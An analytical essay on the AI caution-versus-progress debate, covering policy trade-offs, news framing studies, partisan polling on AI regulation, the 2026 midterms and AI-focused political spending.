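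### Which policies force a choice

The premises apply to some proposals much more than to others.

| Policy | Effect on frontier development | Effect on benefits | Risk of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and audits | Small delay, possibly repaid by fewer halts | Small | Small |
| Dangerous capabilities for vetted users only | Little effect on training | Some users wait or go without | Small |
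| Speed limit on automated AI research | Substantial delay | Many benefits arrive later | Large if one country acts alone |
| Pause in one country | Development stops there for a time | Benefits arrive later, unless rivals supply them | Large once it outlasts the lead |
| Verified slowdown in all leading countries | Substantial delay | Benefits arrive later | Small if verification works |
| Permanent ban in all countries | Development stops | Benefits lost | Small if enforcement works |

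The argument mostly fails when applied to evaluators, audits and restricted access. These measures slow progress somewhat, but less than a serious accident would, and they give a rival little advantage. They resemble the guardrails that most voters preferred to a ban.

The argument is largely sound when applied to a long pause in one country. Benefits would come later, and a competitor could overtake that country before the pause ended. Supporters of such a pause have to claim either that the danger is great enough to justify that loss or that other countries would pause too. The second claim is hard to defend while Trump and the Chinese government both describe AI as a contest.

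A verified joint slowdown would address the worry that rivals will pull ahead, but it would still delay progress. People would die of diseases that a faster industry might have cured in time, and supporters of a slowdown should say so. The calculations above suggest that a fairly small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay. Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero, as Trump does when he calls it a "hoax", has no reason to accept the delay, and evidence about regulation and innovation will not change that person's mind.

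## Whether news coverage reduces the debate to two sides

Most people probably encounter the choice between caution and progress in the news rather than in open letters or policy papers. Critics complain that the news makes the choice look starker than it is. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* calls some coverage alarmist and cites examples such as a headline in which the "godfather of AI" says AI could kill humans. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the magazine that reporting on a new technology splits into two extremes, with some predicting the end of an industry or of democracy and others making great promises.

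The Daily Beast's *Generative AI Isn’t Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster* objects to both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI, because they create unrealistic expectations and misdirected fears. Its writer also asked ChatGPT how the media present AI, and ChatGPT said they often use "both utopian and dystopian terms". This answer is weak evidence about media coverage, since ChatGPT's training text presumably included articles making the same claim.

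Whether the critics are right depends on what they mean by two sides. A story can present AI as either wonderful or disastrous. It can present policy as a choice between slowing down and speeding up. Or it can divide the people who argue about AI into two camps, such as doomers and accelerationists. A story can do one of these without the others. For example, it can weigh AI's medical benefits against its effect on jobs without dividing people into camps.

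### How reporting could produce two sides

Reporters often use a conflict frame, which presents an issue as a fight between people or groups. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast, and 2 percent said too slowly. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* reports the 71 percent correctly, but its summary adds that an "AI hate wave" is emerging as communities "fight back". Some communities are fighting data centres, but a question about AI's pace can't measure hatred. The poll is also a poor basis for a story about a fight, because almost nobody in it wanted AI to go faster.

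Journalists also try to be fair by letting each side speak, which misleads readers when one side has far more evidence or support. Critics call this false balance, and its best-known case is coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although climate scientists had largely agreed on human causes.

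Experts disagree about AI's largest risks. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, two experts argued that AI research poses an existential threat and two argued that it does not. The even split would have been false balance if nearly all researchers had agreed with one pair. But when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers later that year, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was between 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question. The format's main flaw was that it reduced a range of probabilities to a yes or a no, when someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent could have argued for either side.

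Balance is easier to check in a story about a poll, because the poll shows how many people hold each opinion. The Associated Press quoted three members of the public in its report on the AP-NORC poll. Two of them, a truck driver and a teacher, were worried about AI, and the third was not bothered by its speed. That two-to-one split is close to the poll's result, in which 2.4 times as many people found the pace too fast as found it about right.

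Reporters on deadline tend to call well-known people who are easy to quote. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) summarises a study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space and only 6 percent of the experts were women. A few reporters can also write much of the coverage. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four American and British outlets. When so few people speak for a field, two famous opponents can come to represent everyone in it.

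"Doomer", a label for one of the camps, is older than the current argument about AI. In the 2000s it meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and people online later applied it to those who expect AI to lead to catastrophe. Opponents use it more often than the people it describes do. Politico used a similar word in a February 2024 headline, "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying".

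"Accelerationist" also began as an insult. The theorist Benjamin Noys popularised "accelerationism" around 2010 as a criticism of thinkers who wanted to push capitalism to its limits, but in 2022 some technology enthusiasts adopted the word with pride and called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The following year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed "d/acc", which favours speeding up defensive technologies in particular. A story about doomers and accelerationists leaves out most of the many groups that *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists in the debate, which include e/acc, d/acc, regulators, open-source developers, libertarians and security professionals.

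### What researchers have counted

Researchers can test these complaints with a content analysis, in which people or software read many articles and record the same features in each. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) recorded who interprets AI for readers and how. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) looked for signs of both in leading American newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with coverage from the six months after. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared the risks covered by outlets in different countries and with different political leanings.

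| Study | Articles analysed | Period | Method | What it measured about sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers | November 2020 to November 2022 | Eleven human coders, compared with software | Whether an interpretation favoured or opposed AI |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three human coders | Whether an article mentioned benefits, costs or both |
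| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 from 18 free English-language news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Software, plus 400 sentences coded by hand | Nothing directly |
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 from 105 outlets in six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against human coding | Nothing directly |

None of the four studies counted how often an article divides people into two camps, though Vicsek and colleagues come closest. Zai and colleagues drew on a standard list of news frames by Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg but left out its conflict frame. The news articles they studied all date from before November 2024, so they can't show how the press covered the 2026 calls to slow down.

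In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 15 percent of articles mentioned only AI's costs and 18 percent only its benefits. Another 22 percent mentioned both but stressed the costs, and 27 percent mentioned both but stressed the benefits. So a third of the articles covered only one side, and about half covered both but stressed one. The rest either stressed neither or mentioned neither.

Most of the study's 208 articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. Five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. These results are poor evidence that the press swings between extremes. But an article that covers both drawbacks and benefits may still present only an enthusiast and a critic, and the study did not check for that.

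The three newspapers differed in emphasis. Benefits dominated 58 percent of the *Journal*'s articles, 38 percent of the *Times*'s and 29 percent of the *Post*'s. Costs dominated half of the *Post*'s articles. People who read only one of these papers may therefore see mostly one side of the debate rather than two.

Articles differed even more by whom they quoted. Benefits dominated 71 percent of the articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, a group that includes university researchers developing it. The figure was 46 percent for articles that also quoted other people, and 12 percent for those that quoted nobody invested in the product. The quotations may not have caused the slant, since a reporter planning a critical story will look for critics. Activists were the most critical sources, but they appeared in only eight articles.

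The articles Zai and colleagues studied are also hard to fit into two extremes. Of the 2,594 articles in their original sample, the researchers set aside the 39 percent that mentioned AI without interpreting it. Coders could record several interpretations in each remaining article. The most common kind, at 35.5 percent of the total, concerned practical progress, such as usefulness in everyday life, or concrete dangers such as misuse. Scientific and technical uncertainty, which belongs to neither side, came second with 16 percent. A separate category covered both extremes, AI as salvation and AI as apocalypse, and must have made up less than 16 percent because it ranked below uncertainty.

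Journalists supplied 63 percent of the interpretations. Business people supplied 13 percent, scientists 12 percent and politicians 3 percent, so business people and scientists together supplied two-thirds of the interpretations that did not come from journalists. Business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic about AI, and citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts were the most critical. If that pattern still holds, a reporter who calls one company and one campaign group will almost automatically get one enthusiastic view and one critical view.

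The team's human coders found mostly favourable interpretations in the coverage, but its software, which groups words that occur together and scores how positive they are, found mostly unfavourable ones in the same newspapers. Zai and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the software handles context poorly. For example, an article about AI that detects tumours contains many gloomy words but is still good news about AI. Politicians also made up a third of the speakers the software identified, because it counted people who were the subject of a sentence whether or not they said anything about AI. The human coding is more believable, and the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any study that judges the balance of coverage by software alone.

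ChatGPT's launch then changed the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from before and after the launch, using software that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning. The share of articles that described danger at least once rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as common relative to other kinds of situation. Two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent.

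The amount of coverage probably mattered more to readers than its tone. The sites published about 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month afterwards. Articles describing danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, a 7.6-fold increase. The increase would still have been 6.4-fold if their share of coverage had stayed at 37.7 percent. Readers who felt in 2023 that news about AI danger had suddenly increased were right, although most articles still described none. The numbers are approximate because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

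Sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about 30 percent of the danger-related sentences. Vague warnings may do more than specific ones to create two camps, because a reader can weigh a specific danger such as email fraud against a proposed remedy but can do little with "AI risk" in general except take it seriously or dismiss it.

Coverage doesn't split into two sides along outlets' political lines either. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harms mentioned in each article and sort them into seven categories. Among the American outlets, those on the right mentioned social, economic and environmental harms in 26 percent of their articles, compared with 37 percent for those on the left. The centre-right had the highest figure, 40 percent, so the right differed more from the centre-right than from the left.

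Outlets on the right also covered discrimination and toxic content more often than those on the left (36 percent against 25 percent), but the right often meant bias against conservatives, while the left wrote about mortgage software that discriminates against applicants of colour. On the safety of AI systems, outlets on the right focused on extinction and loss of control, and those on the left on systems that work badly. An outlet's politics is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes catastrophic risk seriously. But the right-wing group contributed only about 460 articles, and the study counted only harms, so it can't show whether any outlet weighed them against benefits.

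Coverage can also narrow a debate through how it assigns responsibility. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) studied the impacts, quoted sources and ethical concerns in coverage by the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. When the newspapers discussed who had caused generative AI's ethical problems or should solve them, they pointed to society more often than to individuals. This probably directs readers' attention to companies and laws rather than careless users. The finding is weak evidence about the number of sides, because people who agree that a law is needed can disagree in many ways about what it should require.

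### An ethics camp and a safety camp

The two camps in the news sometimes both want some caution, as in the split that Bristow and colleagues describe. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in March 2023, other researchers who worked on AI's harms objected that it put speculative risks ahead of damage that AI was already doing. According to the stereotype, an ethics camp cares about bias and inequality, attributes them to society and thinks AI is overhyped, while a safety camp cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and thinks the hype is justified.

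Bristow and colleagues argue that this picture is false and harmful. People who work on AI also disagree about whether open models are dangerous, whether AI companies have too much power and whether anyone can measure intelligence, and many hold a mix of views that fits neither camp. The two camps also support many of the same rules, worry that early design mistakes will be hard to undo and don't trust companies to regulate themselves.

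The debate's usual terms are misleading. Bias is called a "near-term" problem but will last for years, while the "long-term" problem of controlling AI may cause serious harm within a decade. "Safety" is misleading if it doesn't cover someone the police arrest because of a faulty algorithm.

Sorting people into camps may make conflict worse. Bristow and colleagues cite policy debates over climate change and the pandemic as examples of how division can weaken a society's response. They want more "surprising validators", people who say openly when they agree with the other group or disagree with their own. They also suggest testing disputed claims, such as whether the two causes compete for money and attention, and making different departments of one institution responsible for different harms.

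Critics could answer that the division is useful even though it oversimplifies. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that the two groups differ over how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this difference contributes to disputes about urgency, money and regulation. If one question affects so much else, a person's answer to it may be a reasonable first summary of their position. Similarly, knowing a voter's party tells you a lot about their views, even though many disagreements don't follow party lines. A survey of researchers could settle this by checking how well their answer on loss of control predicts their other answers. Bristow and colleagues present several maps of opinion but don't include such a survey.

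They also say that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, but they don't support this with a content analysis. They withheld several references to protect individuals and avoid dwelling on single incidents, so readers can't check whether those references support the claims.

A more political objection is that calls for unity favour whoever already has the most influence. Bristow and colleagues describe how talk of extinction can benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investment and encouraging rules that burden smaller rivals. Some researchers on bias therefore want the safety camp to admit, before they cooperate with it, that such talk helps companies whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues consider this condition reasonable. They believe that only a minority reject cooperation altogether, but give no figures.

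The split between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms is hard to find in the general public, whether or not it exists among specialists. Rethink Priorities found that people who worried about one kind of AI risk tended to worry about the others, and experiments have produced little evidence that stories about extinction distract readers from present harms.

If news coverage treats everyone who worries about AI as cautious, it puts a campaigner against biased hiring software on the same side as a campaigner against superintelligence, with accelerationists on the other. The first campaigner might have no objection to faster AI research, and the second might have no opinion on hiring software.

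### A poll retold

The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 shows how a result can change as successive outlets report it. Respondents rated how important it was for the government to pursue various goals on AI. The Associated Press reported, in a story the Los Angeles Times carried, that most adults call several of these goals highly important and that about half say the same about "promoting technological innovation".

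Pointer, writing for The Epoch Times, reports instead that about half of respondents "think the government's support is about promoting technological innovation", and that slightly fewer think it is about competition with China. This turns a result about what people want from the government into one about what they think it is doing. The wording appears in a copy on the website Freedom Bunker, which credits The Epoch Times. Freedom Bunker could have introduced the error, although sites that repost articles seldom rewrite them.

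The ambiguous phrase "say this about" may have caused the mistake. But Pointer gives exact percentages that the Associated Press rounded or left out, so its story must also have drawn on another source, perhaps AP-NORC's own summary. The same story changed "too fast" to "should be slowed" for two age groups, although its first sentence reports the overall result correctly.

The Associated Press reported six goals: human control of AI, protection for workers, less environmental harm, economic growth, innovation and competition with China. Pointer's story kept only human control, innovation and competition with China, even though about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Readers of the shorter list could easily conclude that Americans are divided between controlling AI and racing China, but many respondents rated goals of both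 kinds as highly important.

News coverage doesn't always distort a poll. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports YouGov's result correctly. Sometimes pollsters set up the two sides themselves. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most registered voters in a Fox News poll put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The headline fairly summarizes a question that apparently asked people to rank the two. The 2025 Axios Harris poll also offered only two options, and The Daily Beast summarized the result as Americans wanting companies to "pump the brakes". That goes slightly further than the answers, since some people who chose careful development may have thought companies were already careful enough.

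### Whether coverage changes opinion

Even if the news did present the AI debate as two extremes, readers might not adopt either. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy think tank, claimed that exaggerated fears of generative AI had "crowded out reasonable discussion" and created a "tech panic". It urged lawmakers to hold off on new rules until the panic passed. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for such a panic in the Netherlands and tested whether the news was driving it.

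The researchers combined a content analysis with a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. They used software to score how favourable each sentence about ChatGPT was, drawing on 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023. Over the same months, they asked Dutch adults whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had heard of it rated, on seven-point scales, how much it would affect society and whether it would make society better or worse. The analysis began with 1,212 people, and 750 remained in the last round.

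Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much ChatGPT news each person saw by multiplying the number of days a week the person used an outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks, then adding up the results for all outlets. For example, someone who read a newspaper five days a week and a website two days a week would score 160 if the newspaper had published 20 such articles and the website 30 (5 × 20 + 2 × 30). They then took the logarithm of the score so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results.

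The news helped people find out about ChatGPT. By early 2023, 56 percent had heard of it. In each later round of the survey, 28 to 39 percent of those who had not previously heard of it now had. If the people who left the survey were like those who stayed, about 88 percent knew of it by the autumn. In Dubèl and colleagues' model, 54 percent of people with high news exposure learn about ChatGPT from one round to the next, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure.

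News exposure had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. More positive or negative coverage did not make them expect a better or worse effect on society, and more forcefully worded coverage did not make them expect a larger one. The researchers also tested whether strongly positive or negative coverage made people expect a larger effect than neutral coverage did. The estimate was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations, so any such effect on the average reader between one round and the next must have been very small.

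Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a panic either. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell during the year, and the share of neutral ones rose. People came to expect its effect on society to be slightly smaller and slightly better. These findings don't refute the Center for Data Innovation, because the Dutch press may have been calmer than the American press. Ryazanov and colleagues found much more talk of danger on American, British and Indian sites during some of the same months.

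The study's design may also explain why it found no effect. If most Dutch outlets wrote about ChatGPT in a similar tone, their readers would have seen similar coverage, leaving little difference for the survey to detect. The exposure scores were based on the reading habits people reported in the first round, and some will have changed their habits or skipped the articles about ChatGPT. Participants in experiments have less chance to skip what researchers give them, which may be why extinction stories changed beliefs there, at least for a few minutes.

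Opinion can also become more divided without changing the average. If the same coverage made hopeful readers more hopeful and fearful readers more fearful, the two changes could cancel out. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether people's answers became more spread out over the year, and whether those who read the most about ChatGPT moved further in the direction they already leaned.

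## Political parties, elections and the weight of public opinion

Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" describe small groups of specialists and enthusiasts. If the wider American public ever splits into two camps over AI, the split is more likely to be between Democrats and Republicans, who already disagree on most other issues. In recent surveys the parties gave nearly the same answers to some questions about AI and very different answers to others. Most of the figures below come from 2026 surveys, but the one on trust comes from a March 2025 Pew survey of about 3,600 adults, which Mahoning Matters describes.

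| Survey | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 45% | 38% | 7 |
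| AI Policy Institute, June | Support for export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban a local data centre rather than allow it with no AI rules | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| Mahoning Matters (Pew), March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Los Angeles Times (AP-NORC), September | AI is developing too fast | about three-quarters | about half | over 20 |
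| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The gap tends to grow as the question moves from AI itself to the people in charge of it.

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible". That is true of its statements about keeping AI under control, but more than four in five voters agreed with those, which limited how large a gap could be. The survey included about 339 Republicans. If it included about as many Democrats, chance could produce a gap of more than five points on the off switch, or about seven after weighting, so the parties may not differ on it. The 11-point gap on export controls is probably real. The institute calls it the widest in the study, although its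 figures on data centres show a gap of 14 points.

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of measures against foreign threats and attacks. Besides export controls, these included national-security tests for the most capable models (65 to 56 percent) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 to 65). Democrats were more supportive of government-led safety standards (67 to 61) and international coordination (55 to 49). In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans likewise put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm. A pollster can make either party seem more supportive of regulating AI by choosing which danger to mention.

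Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and pessimism about AI does not explain the gap. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), the parties differed by 24 points on regulation but by only seven on the expected impact of AI, which is about as large a difference as chance could produce. One likely reason for the gap on regulation is that "the government" currently means Trump's administration, so a Republican who answers "too little" is criticising their own party's president. Republicans' greater trust in the United States to regulate AI fits this explanation. Asking both questions again under a Democratic president would test it better.

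Slightly more than half of Republicans nevertheless said the government had done too little. With 510 Republicans in the sample, the true figure could be just under half. Very few Americans of any party said the government had done too much (8 percent overall).

AP-NORC began interviewing ten days after Trump rejected a slowdown, and some Republicans who said the pace was acceptable may have been following his lead. But his position probably doesn't explain the whole partisan gap, because Annenberg had found one of similar size on regulation six months earlier.

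### Putting a politician's name on the issue

Annenberg's question about Harris and Trump shows how far apart the parties can be when a question names politicians. Still, the 65-point gap on AI regulation was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, from 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, concludes that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

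The question about Harris and Trump differed from the others in more than the names, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of a party label. An experiment could do so by describing the same AI bill to everyone, then telling one random group that Trump supports it, another that Democratic leaders do, and a third nothing about who supports it. The experiment by Jungherr and colleagues came fairly close by blaming one party or the other for deceptive uses of AI, but it did not attribute the proposed halt to either party.

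Opinions of AI companies have also begun to divide by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans, so the newspaper goes too far when it writes that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of such companies.

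Anthropic's scores differed by only one point between the parties, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company had refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A public quarrel with a president does not automatically divide opinion of a company along party lines, at least when much of the public may not have heard about it. The ranking had not included Anthropic before, so there are no earlier scores to compare.

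### How a new issue becomes partisan

The Center for the Governance of AI found in 2018 that Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of developing AI. By 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found no gap in concern between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. These surveys used different questions, so they are only rough evidence that Democrats have become the warier party.

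Part of the change comes from concern about AI's environmental impact. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about it rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, and Democrats drove much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, offers the most detailed explanation of how such divisions arise. It examines why American state legislators of both parties often cooperated on AI between 2019 and 2022, and identifies four triggers that can end that cooperation.

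A legislator can describe software that assesses welfare claims as a way to speed up slow offices or as a source of hidden bias, and the two definitions of the problem appeal to people with different political commitments.

Legislators who agree on the problem may still disagree about which policy to use. Creating a task force is a small commitment, whereas a new regulator or a tax on robots revives old arguments about the size of government.

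The choice of participants can have the same effect. Academics can be credible to both parties, but a civil rights group or a technology executive may provoke opposition from one of them.

The remaining trigger for party conflict is the policy area to which legislators attach the issue. Political scientists call areas such as education, policing and insurance "policy subsystems", each with its own officials, lobbyists and long-standing disputes. A bill on AI in policing gets drawn into the parties' existing dispute about crime and race, but there is little existing conflict over planning for natural disasters. Because AI touches so many areas, supporters of a rule could choose the one in which to propose it. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping" and think it helped legislators avoid party conflict.

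The evidence comes from a survey and four case studies. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of less than 2 percent. The legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI, but the sample resembled legislators as a whole fairly well, with slightly more Republicans. The case studies followed debates over AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The researchers chose binding regulation because it is a hard test of cooperation between the parties. But they included only bills that became law, which left out any that failed because the parties disagreed, so the cases may make the early period look more cooperative than it was.

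The survey also predates ChatGPT. Since then, according to Jacobson and colleagues, AI has become linked to issues the parties already dispute, lobbying has become better coordinated, and proposals have moved from calling for study groups to calling for enforceable rules. The 2026 polls fit this account. Data centres tie AI to energy and the environment, where Democrats want more government action, and export controls tie it to rivalry with China, which Republicans emphasise.

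Beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI could become a larger source of conflict between the parties. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, including whether it would help workers or replace them.

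The researchers used latent class analysis, which sorts people by the pattern of their answers instead of by age or party. For instance, if people who expect AI to replace workers usually also expect it to harm consumers, the method will tend to group them together. It produced four groups, of which the most hopeful expected AI to assist workers and bring cheaper, better products. The most threatened expected companies to use it to replace human skills and save money.

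These beliefs strongly predicted which policies people wanted. People who felt threatened preferred rules or bans that would delay job losses, while hopeful people preferred retraining, education and help with changing industries. The beliefs also tended to match people's existing politics, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit this.

A single survey can't establish Dolan's suggestion that voters adopt the opinions of their chosen leaders. People may have chosen a party for reasons that also shape their views of AI, such as how much they trust large companies. The two sets of policies are also compatible, since a government could slow some job losses and pay for retraining. It is hard to judge how soon a partisan battle might come, because Dolan doesn't report how large the groups are or how strongly they are linked to party.

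### Why a large majority may change little

Politicians care how many voters support a policy, but they care more about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 80 percent of voters want stricter rules on AI and 20 percent do not. If 2 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who promises stricter rules gains 1.6 percent of all voters (0.80 × 0.02) and loses 2 percent (0.20 × 0.10), so she is better off siding with the minority.

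Those numbers are invented, and nothing in the polls suggests that ordinary opponents of AI rules feel more strongly than supporters do. But a well-funded industry can act as the determined minority. Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people without prompting, is also low for AI. In Jain's survey before the election, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

Voters who care about AI may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest favored one or the other. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but that did not turn into trust in his opponents. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher quoted in the report on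 the poll, was frustrated with Trump's position but said, "I don't think the Democrats would do a better job per se."

An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March had already found that respondents did not trust either party to handle AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026).

When a poll doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, its results don't show how many voters favor neither party on AI. In April, Fox News asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51 percent said the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. That leaves only 3 percent with no preference, so the poll probably did not offer "neither" as an answer.

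### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November, after a campaign in which data centres were a prominent subject. Pollsters' estimates of the share of voters to whom AI mattered range from almost none to more than half.

Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue (cited in Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

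These results are compatible because a question about the most important issue counts only voters who rank AI first, while a question about major factors lets voters name AI alongside the cost of living and health care. Asking whether AI was a major factor also reminds people of the subject, so it overstates how much they were thinking about it when they voted. Asking for the most important issue understates AI's effect, because a voter angry about an electricity bill that she blames on a data centre may answer "cost of living".

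The economy clearly mattered more than AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the vote. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, and voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that the war in Iran had angered voters. These causes are enough to explain a Democratic victory without AI.

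Some advocates claim a larger role for the issue. Climate Power, a campaign group, publicised an exit poll that it says gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But voters can prefer a party on an issue without choosing it for that reason. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed having one in their area and still voted Republican.

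*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points to Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who both campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. But Democrats won in many places that year, and Reason notes that those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than the others. Reason argues that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats could not stand out by attacking them. Democrats may also have raised the subject more often in districts that were harder to win.

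Local ballot measures give much better evidence of opinion turning directly into policy, because voters decided the question themselves. Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments. A Reason article published the day after the vote counted two exceptions.

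Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same *Newsweek* event that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed such measures. Voters in both parties acted on their opinions about local data centres, even though those opinions had hardly affected their choice of candidate.

The measures are weaker evidence of support for slowing frontier AI. Many people objected to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, and the votes took place only where the question was on the ballot. Some of the 27 measures expressed opposition without necessarily restricting anything. But opposition extended beyond those towns. EconoTimes cites a national poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community.

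### Money on both sides

Two networks of political committees focused mainly on AI policy. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman |
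| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often (85 percent against 59), but many of them were almost certain to win anyway. A committee can raise its success rate by giving money to candidates in safe seats. Such donations may still buy access to lawmakers, which the success rate does not measure.

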